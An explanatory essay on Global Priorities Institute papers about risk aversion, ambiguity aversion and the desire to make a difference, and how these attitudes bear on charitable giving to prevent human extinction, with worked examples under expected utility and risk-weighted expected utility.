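# Risk aversion, the desire to make a difference and the prevention of human extinction: the Global Priorities Institute papers

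## The case for preventing extinction and two kinds of risk aversion

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are those that make the future long and good. Longtermists usually rank preventing human extinction among the highest of these priorities, because extinction would rule out every life that might have followed. The standard argument is that even a small chance of preventing extinction has high expected value, because the value at stake is enormous. Some people accept these estimates of the chance and the value but still hesitate to fund this work, because their money will almost certainly achieve nothing and they would rather be sure of doing some good. Whether this risk aversion gives them a reason to spend the money elsewhere depends on whether they are averse to risk in the good they themselves do or in how good the whole world turns out.

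The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) released four working papers on the subject in 2022. GPI was a group of philosophers, economists and psychologists at the University of Oxford who studied how to do the most good. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, according to its own *History of GPI*. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, looked at risk in the value of the world. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, asked how donors who dislike risk should divide their money. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, examined donors who dislike risk in their own contribution. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, asked whether respect for future people requires caution on their behalf. Buchak's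 paper appeared in *Utilitas* in 2023, and the other three followed in 2024, in *The Monist*, *Philosophical Studies* and *Noûs* respectively.

### A small probability times a vast value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) is the main statement of the argument that expected value favours work on the far future. Its most cautious estimate of the number of future lives is 10¹⁴, which assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, a period within the usual lifespan of a mammalian species. If a programme lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, it is worth as much in expectation as saving a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). On the paper's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, which allows for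 space settlement and digital minds, the same reduction in risk is worth 10¹⁶ lives.

The calculation assumes that value is measured by total welfare, that the average future life is well worth living, and that welfare in the distant future matters as much as welfare today. It also assumes that options should be ranked by expected value, and risk aversion calls this last assumption into question.

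To turn the argument into advice about money, Greaves and MacAskill compared several ways of reducing catastrophic risk with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their estimates of the lives saved, or the equivalent, by each $100 vary with the expected number of future people:

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
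|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the AI row beats bednets in every column, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that spending $1 billion would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The asteroid figures have much firmer support, but in the last column they fall far short of bednets. So the case for spending to prevent extinction in particular depends heavily on the larger estimates of the future's size.

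The probabilities are even smaller for a single donor. Greaves and MacAskill scale the effect in proportion to the gift. If $1 billion spent on asteroids cut the century's risk of a collision by 1 in 120,000, a gift of $10,000 would cut it by 1 in 12 billion. The expected value per dollar stays the same, so the smaller probability makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value, but it might matter a great deal to someone who dislikes risk.

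### Two ways to model a dislike of risk

In the sense that all these papers share, a person is risk averse about a good if she always prefers a gamble to any mean-preserving spread of it. In the simplest case, she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A mean-preserving spread moves some of a gamble's probability from the middle towards both extremes while keeping the average the same. For example, an even chance of 25 or 75 units of some good is a mean-preserving spread of 50 units for certain. The shift need not be symmetrical. Buchak gives the example of 4 units for certain, spread into a 0.2 chance of 2, a 0.4 chance of 4 and a 0.4 chance of 5, which still averages 4.

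Orthodox decision theory explains this preference by the shape of the utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of the good. If the function is concave, every further unit adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, fifty units for certain have a utility of √50, about 7.07, while the even chance of 25 or 75 has an expected utility of (5 + 8.66)/2, about 6.83. This person therefore prefers the certain fifty units, and would accept any certain amount above roughly 46.7 in place of the gamble. She still maximises expected utility, but her utility does not rise in proportion to the amount of the good.

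Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, developed a different model, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which leaves the value of outcomes alone and changes the weight they receive. It uses a risk function R, which takes a probability and returns another number between 0 and 1. R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R rises continuously in between. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Then, as Pettigrew sets it out,

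REU = [R(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − R(p₂ + p₃)] × u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)] × u₂ + R(p₃) × u₃.

The weight of an outcome is R applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus R applied to the probability of doing better. If R(x) = x, the weights are the ordinary probabilities and REU equals expected utility. Pettigrew uses functions of the form R(x) = xᵏ. When k is above 1, the function is convex and moves weight from better outcomes to worse ones.

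Buchak's example of a trip to the beach shows the size of the effect. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its expected utility is 4. With R(x) = x², the weights become 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the REU is 3.12. The weight on cold weather rises and the weight on hot weather falls by more than half, although the probabilities and utilities stay the same.

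Pettigrew shows why a second model of risk aversion is needed with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets as much pleasure from her two-hundredth new species as from her first. Her utility is linear in the number of new species she sees, so a concave utility function cannot explain any caution she shows. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has an expected utility of 50, against 49 for the first, so expected utility theory requires her to choose the second. Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the first.

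REU permits that choice. A sure 49 has an REU of 49 whatever the risk function, because the weights add to 1. The gamble has an REU of [1 − R(½)] × 0 + R(½) × 100, or 100 × R(½). Sheila should therefore take the sure thing whenever R(½) is below 0.49. If R(x) = xᵏ, this means (½)ᵏ < 0.49, which holds when k is above about 1.03. Slight risk aversion is enough because the two options have similar expected utilities.

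Pettigrew calls a person with k = 1.5 moderately risk averse. She would take 36 birds for certain over an even chance of 100, and 72 over an 80% chance of 100. These trades seem ordinary, but the same function can drastically change the weight given to very small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome gets a weight of (10⁻⁶)^1.5, or one in a billion, which is a thousandth of the weight expected utility would give it. A one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about 1.5 in a million, slightly more than under expected utility. Arguments about extinction involve tiny probabilities of both very good and very bad outcomes, so risk aversion that seems mild in choices about birds can matter enormously in those arguments.

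The two models sometimes give the same answer. A person with square-root utility and a person with linear utility and k = 2 both value an even chance of 100 units or nothing at 25 units for certain. If each also receives 100 units whatever happens, their valuations differ. The second person still values the gamble at 25 units above her new minimum, because under REU with linear utility, adding a fixed amount to every outcome doesn't change any comparison. The first now values it at about 46 units above the minimum, because the square root flattens out as the total grows. Buchak also points to the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people have these preferences, which no assignment of utilities can reconcile with expected utility but a convex risk function can accommodate.

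None of this settles which rule a morally motivated donor should follow. Pettigrew argues that consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best outcome, specifies which ends to pursue but not how to pursue them under uncertainty. On this view, a utilitarian could count pleasure and pain exactly as Greaves and MacAskill do and still refuse to maximise the expected total.

### Risk in one's own difference and risk in the world

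So far the good in question has been birds or an unnamed quantity, but a donor may be averse to risk in either of two things. One is the difference she makes, which Greaves and colleagues define as how much better the outcome is if she acts than if she does nothing. This is difference-making risk aversion. The other is the value of the world as a whole, including everything she doesn't affect. This is axiological risk aversion, named after axiology, the theory of how good different outcomes are.

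If everything outside a person's control has a fixed value, it hardly matters whether she is averse to risk in the value of the world or in the difference she makes. The value of the world is then her difference plus a constant, so any gamble that is more spread out in one is more spread out in the other. Buchak calls this fixed background a flat status quo, and notes that people who care about making the most difference with their own money in effect assume one, because doing nothing always counts as a difference of zero.

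Uncertainty about the rest of the world can pull the two apart. Buchak imagines a charity whose vitamins work against a disease that may or may not be present in the population. If the disease is present, the world is 3 units worse than it would otherwise be, and a $200 donation does 4 units of good. If the disease is absent, the donation does 2. Suppose that the chance of disease is one half, and add to Buchak's case a second charity that does 3 units of good for certain:

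| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| World with no donation | −3 | 0 |
| Difference made by vitamins | +4 | +2 |
| Difference made by the sure charity | +3 | +3 |
| World after giving to vitamins | 1 | 2 |
| World after giving to the sure charity | 0 | 3 |

Both donations do 3 units of good on average. A donor who dislikes risk in the difference she makes will choose the sure charity, since the vitamins' 4 or 2 units are a mean-preserving spread of its 3. A donor who dislikes risk in the state of the world will choose the vitamins, which act as insurance because they do the most good when the world is worst. They leave the world at 1 or 2, and the sure charity's 0 or 3 is a mean-preserving spread of that. If the disease did not affect the first row, both donors would choose the sure charity.

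Extinction fits this pattern, with far larger numbers. Measured by the difference a donor makes, spending to prevent it is about as risky as giving can be, because it will almost certainly achieve nothing but has a minute chance of achieving something immense. Yet humanity's survival is in doubt whether or not she gives, so the value of the world is already a gamble, and her money only shifts the odds a little. Greaves and MacAskill thought that risk aversion seemed to strengthen the case for longtermism, because longtermist work averts catastrophes. That can only be true of aversion to risk in the value of the world, and Greaves and colleagues later wrote that even this kind can either strengthen or weaken the case. Pettigrew reaches the opposite conclusion to Greaves and MacAskill, because a surviving humanity might also suffer on a vast scale. Aversion to risk in the difference one makes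 does count against spending to prevent extinction, but Greaves and colleagues deny that it expresses pure benevolence.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Risk aversion concerns gambles with given probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for such gambles over ones whose probabilities nobody can specify. The usual illustration, from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, has two urns, each holding 100 red or black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mix. A player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a named colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour is named. No single set of probabilities fits this pattern, because red and black would each have to be less likely than one half in the second urn, but their probabilities must add up to one.

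One common model gives the player a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For example, she might think the chance of red in the second urn is between 40% and 60%, which makes the bet worth between $40 and $60 in expectation. If she puts three quarters of the weight on the lower figure and one quarter on the higher, she values the bet at $45, compared with $50 for the same bet on the first urn. Buchak stresses that a person can have this attitude without being risk-averse, and vice versa. Greaves and MacAskill hold that the attitude is not rational, while Buchak notes that many philosophers think rationality doesn't require exact probabilities.

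A donor may be averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes or about how the world goes overall. The first kind of aversion seems to count against longtermist spending, because trials can measure what bednets do and nothing comparable exists for most work on extinction. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the distinction with the same urns. Suppose a player already stands to win $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red, and she is offered an extra bet on black from either urn. Taken alone, the bet on the known urn is less ambiguous, but if she bets on black in the unknown urn, she is certain to win $100 whatever the ball's colour. Published estimates of the risk of extinction already range from about 1% to about 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that money for pandemic preparedness would make the world's prospects more ambiguous.

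## Aversion to risk in the difference one makes

A purely benevolent person, as Greaves and colleagues use the term, prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. Donors more often say that they want to make a difference, and thinking this way has the practical merit of keeping their attention on things they can affect. But this aim differs from person to person, because each wants the improvement to come from her, whereas everyone who wants the world to be better wants the same thing. Greaves and colleagues looked for cases where this distinction affects people's choices, and the most serious ones they found involve donors who dislike risk.

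### Rescuers and disasters

In their simplest case, a child is drowning in a pond and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta wants to be the one who does it, so she jumps in first. She makes a difference in the direct causal sense because she pulls the child out, but the child gains nothing from this and may face more danger. Greaves and colleagues therefore set the causal sense aside and compare the outcome of acting with the outcome of doing nothing. By that measure, Jacinta should let Abdullah jump in.

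Comparing outcomes can still produce strange wishes. Jon is about to help after a landslide. If it was severe, he will save six people and 14 will die anyway. If it was mild, he will save two and one will die. If he always prefers to make the bigger difference, he must hope for the severe landslide, and so for 13 more deaths. Greaves and colleagues give this case little weight, because the wish can't lead Jon to act badly. He helps either way, and if he could control the landslide's severity, preventing the worse one would count towards the difference he makes.

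Uncertainty also causes no problems if a donor maximises the expected difference she makes. This is the expected value of the world if she acts, minus its expected value if she does nothing. The amount subtracted is the same for all her options, so she ranks them as someone maximising the expected value of the world would. Problems arise when she is averse to risk in the difference she makes.

### Two cautious donors

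Mustafa has $1,000 to give. He is considering the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run, and he expects the malaria charity to do slightly more good. Giving it all the money would maximise expected value, but he prefers to split the donation. If the two charities' outcomes are independent, splitting cuts the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to 25%.

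Suppose that $1,000 given to the malaria charity does 10 units of good if that charity works, and $1,000 given to the deworming charity does 9 if that one works. Giving everything to the malaria charity then does 5 units of good on average, and an even split does 4.75. But if Mustafa's utility is the square root of the difference he makes, the split has an expected utility of 1.86, compared with 1.58 for the malaria charity alone.

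Evie also has $1,000. She accepts that giving to extinction prevention has a much higher expected value, but she prefers global health because the chance that her gift would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴). On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, that gift would save one life in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets has roughly a one-in-four chance of saving a life. If her utility is the square root of the number of lives she saves, the extinction gift is worth 10⁻²⁴ × 10¹², or a trillionth of a unit, and the bednets are worth a quarter of a unit. The future would have to hold more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ lives for her to prefer extinction prevention.

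Both donors could say that they are being careful with charitable money, as a sensible investor is with savings, but this explains their choices only if they are being careful about the difference they themselves make. The value of the world is uncertain for countless reasons unrelated to Mustafa's $1,000. Splitting the money does not generally make the world's prospects safer, although Buchak finds that aversion to risk in the world's value can sometimes favour splitting as well. Evie's gift is a long shot only when judged by the difference it makes, since humanity's survival is in doubt whether or not she gives. A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities would also support her only if applied to that difference, because the chance that her gift matters is tiny and the chance of extinction is much larger.

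### The dominance argument

A benevolent person should prefer one option to another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some state that might be actual. Difference-making risk aversion satisfies this principle, known as statewise dominance, because subtracting the value of doing nothing from both options in each state doesn't change how they rank in that state.

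Stochastic dominance is a more demanding test. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance for some level. It makes no difference which states produce the good outcomes, only how likely each level is. Greaves and colleagues show how a donor can fail this test with an example they call "Swap and sweeten", in which everything depends on a fair coin and x is some positive amount:

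| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if she chooses B | 10 | 20 + x |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 20 + x |

B stochastically dominates A. Both are certain to yield at least 10 and have an even chance of yielding at least 20, but only B can yield 20 + x. Greaves and colleagues also argue that B is better than A by introducing a third option, C, which yields 10 on heads and 20 on tails. C swaps A's two outcomes, and since the coin is fair, someone who cares only about the world should be indifferent between A and C. B is C with x added on tails, so it is better than C and therefore better than A.

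The donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes must choose between a sure difference of 10 (A) and an even chance of 0 or 20 + x (B). With square-root utility, A is worth √10, about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. At x = 19, she turns down B even though it does 19.5 units of good on average, nearly twice as much as A. The working paper gives the limit as 2.5, which is correct for the version Greaves used in a talk on the paper, where B also adds x on heads. Under REU with linear utility and k = 1.5, the value Pettigrew calls moderate, she chooses A whenever x is below about 8.3. Any continuous form of this aversion gives the same result for some small x, because at x = 0 the difference B makes is a mean-preserving spread of the difference A makes.

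Her mistake is leaving out the first row of the table. B does its good when the coin lands tails, which is when the world would otherwise be at its worst, and the difference B makes doesn't show that by itself.

This account of benevolence is persuasive, but it doesn't determine which gift Evie should choose. Suppose the world is worth 0 if humanity dies out early and some large amount V if it survives, and that a gift to global health adds a small amount h in either case. The extinction gift gives a better chance of reaching V, but only the health gift gives any chance of reaching V + h. Neither option dominates the other, so a benevolent person might still choose global health for some other reason.

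More uncertainty about the world could change this. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, showed that if the value of everything outside a person's control is uncertain enough, many options with higher expected value stochastically dominate their rivals, even when they would not do so in isolation. Roughly, if the background is spread so widely that neighbouring levels of value are about equally likely, each unit of expected good raises the chance of reaching any given level by about the same amount, however risky its source. This counts against Mustafa, whose stakes are small and whose probabilities are moderate. It may not count against Evie, because the result fails when the advantage in expected value depends on a sufficiently tiny chance of an extreme payoff, and one in a trillion trillion is plausibly tiny enough.

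### When two donors both play safe

Greaves and colleagues' other argument needs two people. Rio and Renzo each choose between two programmes. Safe saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose Risky, exactly one of them will save four lives and the other none. Take x = 0.5, so that these are the total numbers of lives saved, net of the harm:

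| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

If each has square-root utility in the difference he himself makes, Safe is worth √1.5, about 1.22, and Risky is worth half of √4, or 1. Each therefore chooses Safe whatever the other does, and they achieve 3 in total. If both had chosen Risky, they would have achieved 4 for certain, because their individual risks cancel out. If they were instead averse to risk in the total, Rio would prefer Risky when he expected Renzo to choose it, since 4 for certain is better than an even chance of 1.5 or 5.5.

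Well-meaning people often fail to achieve the best result together. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly about the other. Greaves and colleagues blame failures of this sort on false beliefs, poor communication or disagreement about the facts, and they want a definition that leaves them out. They start from the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody would want to depart alone. Strong collective defeat occurs when people agree on the probabilities, yet for every Nash equilibrium some other available combination is at least as good in every state and better in some. It can't happen to people who all maximise expected value on a shared scale of goodness, because the combination with the highest expected value is itself an equilibrium. The Collective Defeat Argument then runs as follows:

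1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to strong collective defeat.
2. Difference-making risk aversion can lead to it.
3. Therefore difference-making risk aversion is not truly benevolent.

Greaves and colleagues admit that this is not "entirely watertight", since someone could deny that benevolence has to protect people from collective defeat. In her talk, Greaves gave a reason for such doubt, namely that neither donor can make both of them choose differently. The paper's answer is that benevolence counts as a virtue because people who have it tend to do good, and that this should remain true when several people have it at once.

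Another of their own examples causes more difficulty. Hong and Liu both care only about how many lives are saved in total, but Hong is risk averse about that total and Liu is not. With small numbers filled in for the paper's variables, their choices save these numbers of lives, depending on a coin toss where two figures appear:

| | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
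| Hong does B | 98 | 49 or 149 |

Liu goes by the average and prefers B whatever Hong does. Hong, whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, also prefers B whatever Liu does. So both choose B and save 49 or 149 lives, depending on the toss. If both had chosen A, they would have saved one more life on either result. This is strong collective defeat, even though neither of them is concerned with making a difference.

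Greaves and colleagues suggest two replies. Perhaps at least one of the pair isn't truly benevolent, because benevolence requires a particular attitude to risk. Or perhaps the definition should also exclude people whose attitudes to risk differ. The amended argument still applies to Rio and Renzo, whose attitudes are identical, but the more exceptions the definition contains, the more it looks designed to produce the conclusion. The dominance argument needs no such amendment, so the overall case depends more on it.

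Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by disliking risk in the difference they make together. It is hard to see why the group should include only the two of them, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that enlarging it leads to ordinary benevolence. The result would not be quite the same, because even a group containing everyone would choose A in "Swap and sweeten" if it disliked risk in the difference it made compared with doing nothing.

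### Unknown probabilities

Donors who are averse to ambiguity in the difference they make can end up making the same kinds of choice. Suppose Catalina wants to influence whichever party wins an election, but cannot say how likely each is to win. By befriending both, she can ensure that she does the same amount of good whichever wins. If she instead disliked ambiguity in how the nation fares, she would do better to befriend only the party that would govern worse, as insurance against its winning.

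The collective problem arises again when two donors, Bussaba and Rochana, each bet on one of Ellsberg's two urns. Bussaba wins if a black ball comes out of her chosen urn, and Rochana wins if a red one comes out of hers. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. If each donor treats the unknown urn as a 45% chance, like the ambiguity-averse player described earlier, she values that bet at 0.45 × 10.5, or about 4.7 lives, and the known urn at 5. Both choose the known urn, and since exactly one of them must win, they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have been certain to do as much good as saving 10.5 lives.

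The dominance argument does not apply here, at least to a donor whose ambiguity aversion fits this model and who is not averse to risk. If one option stochastically dominates another under every set of probabilities she considers possible, it also has the higher expected value under each of them. Subtracting the expected value of doing nothing does not change that ranking, so both her most pessimistic and her most optimistic estimates are higher for the dominant option. Greaves therefore suggested that this kind of ambiguity aversion may be easier to defend than the corresponding risk aversion. Whether such aversion favours global health over extinction prevention is still uncertain, because the effects of bednets on the further future are also extremely ambiguous.

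### Meaning and waste

Greaves and colleagues conclude only that these preferences don't express benevolence, not that they are wrong, and they allow that other things matter morally. They suspect that many donors want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone who saves hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant with her life, whereas if she gives the same money to prevent extinction, her sacrifice will almost certainly have achieved nothing.

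Their evidence that such preferences are common is anecdotal. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) report an indirectly relevant experiment in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*. They recruited 1,506 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 1,245. Participants earned 75 pence by completing surveys and could give some or all of it to real charities. Some charities were almost certain to succeed, like a soup kitchen, while others had a small, hard-to-quantify chance of success, like efforts to prevent nuclear war. In one part of the experiment, participants saw one charity of each type, and in another they saw a single charity picked at random.

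Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes predicted that people averse to risk or ambiguity would favour the sure things. They found little or no evidence of this, and further tests suggested that any effect was negligible. But when people saw a single charity, a purely altruistic motive, as opposed to enjoyment of giving, predicted donations to the long shots. This fits the suspicion that something other than benevolence draws people to sure things. However, the experiment measured general attitudes to risk, and someone willing to gamble with her own money may still dislike the risk that her donation achieves nothing. Other laboratory evidence on whether people treat charitable risks differently is mixed. *Risk decision* reports similar risk-taking for oneself and for charity, whereas an earlier experiment found more risk-taking for oneself.

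Greaves and colleagues doubt that the appeal to meaning is coherent. Most of these donors seek meaning through benevolence, and a donor who learns that her preferences work against benevolence can hardly go on thinking that acting on them gives her life meaning. They contrast her with Jim, from a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. He doesn't claim that his reluctance to shoot is benevolent, so it can count as a separate moral reason. This reply works against donors who want above all to do good, but it is much weaker against someone who simply wants to have helped somebody in her lifetime and never thought of that as pure benevolence.

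According to Greaves and colleagues, the philosopher Bradley Monton went further in 2019 and argued that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value in cases like Evie's, because her sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the rule is to ignore any tiny chance of making a difference, it faces a problem much like Rio and Renzo's. Suppose that 100,000 donors with $10,000 each ignore chances below one in a million. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for asteroids, each donor could cut the century's risk of a collision by only 1 in 12 billion, so none of them gives. Their combined $1 billion would have cut it by 1 in 120,000, a chance that none of them would have ignored if the whole sum had been hers.

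Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, thinking about a whole series of decisions, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This reverses another argument, which appeals to the long run in favour of caution. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many gifts like Mustafa's, but Evie could make a thousand gifts and still have only a one in 10²¹ chance of ever making a difference.

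All these preferences also depend on what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept the idea of doing nothing for the sake of argument, but they note that if it makes no clear sense, or has no moral importance, that is enough reason to reject difference-making risk aversion. Suppose that Evie already has a standing order to a charity that prevents extinction. If doing nothing means letting the order run, then switching to bednets becomes the gamble, with a likely small gain and a minute chance of losing the whole future. The same aversion is now a reason for her to leave the money where it is. Comparing the options directly would avoid a baseline, but Greaves and colleagues say that a risk-averse donor's preferences would then be cyclic.

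Side effects make the baseline matter even more. Almost any action changes who meets whom and which accidents happen, so it shifts good and bad luck between states of the world, much as C does with A's outcomes. This may not make the world's overall prospects worse, but a donor who compares each state with what would have happened without her action sees many ways she might do harm. If she is averse enough to that risk, even bednets will no longer seem safe to her, and she may do nothing at all.

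Researchers have nonetheless treated the attitude as a serious option. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* defines it as aversion to doing no tangible good or causing harm, and models it separately from ambiguity aversion and from the wish to avoid the worst states of the world. A practical argument for it is that donors know far more about the effects of a gift than about the total value of the world. A donor who considers only the difference she makes can also ignore facts that seem irrelevant. A comment on *Concerns with difference making risk aversion* points out that the main alternatives have problems too. If a donor's utility depends on the state of the whole world and has no upper or lower limit, tiny chances of vast payoffs can dominate her decisions. If it has limits, her choices may depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

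The strongest defence of the attitude is that it is not self-centred. People object when a foundation spends millions on something that will almost certainly achieve nothing, even though the money is not theirs and the spending makes their own lives no less meaningful. They may think that resources should do actual good, whoever provides them, and that a chance of having done good is a poor substitute. This answers the charge that donors like Evie care too much about their own role. But the dominance argument still applies, because an onlooker with this attitude would want the donor in "Swap and sweeten" to choose A, even though B gives the world better prospects.

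## Aversion to risk in how good the world turns out

A donor who dislikes risk in the value of the world wants to make the worst outcomes less likely. If extinction is the worst outcome, she has an extra reason to prevent it. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and survival 100, and a programme cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. Expected value rises from 99 to 99.1. With R(x) = x², REU rises from 98.01 to 98.21, so the programme is worth about twice as much to her as to someone who maximises expected value.

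This happens because a convex risk function is steepest near 1. A small rise in the probability of survival therefore increases its weight by more than the rise itself when survival is already likely, and by less when it is unlikely. Raising the probability from 1% to 1.1% also adds 0.1 in expected value, but only about 0.002 in REU.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak applies this contrast to charities. She imagines a world that will probably go on much as it is (value 0) but might turn out terribly (−100) or wonderfully (100). "Existential insurance", such as work against nuclear war, makes the terrible outcome less likely. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a project to colonise other galaxies, makes the wonderful one more likely. A health programme makes the ordinary outcome slightly better. She sets the programmes up so that each adds 1 unit of expected value. If the terrible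 and wonderful outcomes each start with a 5% chance, and R(x) = x², the gains are:

| Programme | Effect | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Chance of −100 falls from 5% to 4% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Health | Ordinary outcome rises from 0 to 1.11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket | Chance of 100 rises from 5% to 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

Anyone with a convex risk function ranks the programmes in this order, and anyone with a concave one ranks them in reverse. Buchak finds it surprising that neither ranking puts the health programme first. Both rankings are based on the value of the world. If the donor considered only the difference she made, the insurance would offer a 1% chance of 100 units, which has an REU of 0.01, and the health programme would offer a 90% chance of 1.11 units, which has an REU of 0.9.

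Ambiguity aversion does favour the health programme. Suppose the insurance might cut the chance of disaster by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points. Someone who puts three quarters of the weight on the lower figure, and is otherwise neutral about risk, values the insurance at 0.5 units. Someone who also has R(x) = x² values it at 0.96, nearly the same as the 1.00 for the health programme. In practice the programmes won't have equal expected values, so Buchak's ranking shows only the direction in which each attitude shifts the comparison.

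Her results on splitting donations assume that the world would be equally good in every state without the donation, so they also apply to a donor who cares about the difference they make. Suppose each of two charities has an equal chance of doing 1 or 2 units of good per $100. Giving $200 to one charity or $100 to each does 3 units on average. With R(x) = x², the single gift has an REU of 2.5. The split has an REU of 2.625 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if one charity does 2 units exactly when the other does 1. Ambiguity aversion favours splitting in a narrower range of cases, when one charity's probability of success is low whenever the other's is high.

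When the status quo is itself a gamble, caution can require giving everything to one option, as with the vitamins that work against a possible disease. Similarly, a donor who knows that everyone else supports one charity should give all her money to the other, to hedge the group's bet. In the lecture that became the paper, which the Global Priorities Institute (2019) transcribed, Buchak said that what matters is for altruists as a whole to diversify. The case for splitting donations is therefore stronger for a large foundation than for someone with $200.

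### Whether altruists should be cautious at all

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects the starting point. He thinks choices that affect others differ importantly from choices that affect oneself, and that a donor choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should maximise its expected total. In an earlier paper on the same question, Snowden (2015) concedes that caution in the short term may be a sensible way for a donor to avoid losing the motivation to give.

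An example in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson 2022) can be used to support Snowden's view. A donor can cure one person of blindness for certain, or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and nobody knows which of them would benefit. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cure if the donor chooses the certain cure, and a 1.01 in 10,000 chance if she gambles. Every patient should therefore want her to gamble, however cautious that patient is. This argument is harder to make about extinction, because most of the people at stake would never exist if it happened.

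Wilkinson's paper examines Zhao's argument about long series of decisions, which the philosopher Johanna Thoma has also made. The most plausible form of the argument assumes that a person chooses a plan for the whole series and sticks to it. Wilkinson proves a version of the result for both models of risk aversion, under certain technical conditions, but denies that it makes risk aversion irrelevant in practice.

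The number of decisions required can be very large. With square-root utility, the gamble on curing 101 people overtakes the certain cure only after about 2,540 repetitions. For REU with R(x) = x², it takes roughly 320,000. Wilkinson mistakenly gives this figure as 11. Eleven such gambles have an REU of about 1.1, against 11 for the certain cures. The correction helps Wilkinson's case. However many decisions lie ahead, risk-averse and risk-neutral people will disagree about some choice with high enough stakes. Wilkinson's examples include a political leader deciding whether to start a war.

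The long-run argument applies especially poorly to extinction. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a planner with R(x) = x² who refuses an even chance of losing 1 unit of welfare or gaining 2, since its REU is −0.25. She would accept three independent gambles of this kind together, because their combined REU is about 0.09. But this reasoning assumes that losing one gamble doesn't prevent her from taking the next, and extinction would end the series. A planner who expects to face many favourable gambles should therefore be more averse to extinction than one who looks only a step or two ahead.

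### Pettigrew's four futures

All this assumes that survival is better than extinction. Pettigrew adds a future that is much worse. In his long happy future, 10 billion people at a time live lives of extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. Each year of such a life counts as one unit, which gives 10¹⁹ units. In the long miserable future, the same number of people live equally long in constant suffering, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy, for a total of −10¹⁹. Between them are extinction within a century and a middling future, which covers everything from a long mediocre history to a shorter happy one. The last row of the table gives the weights under REU for k = 1.5:

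| | Long happy | Middling | Extinction | Long miserable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10⁴ | −10¹⁹ |
| Probability | 10⁻⁵ | about 0.99 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ |
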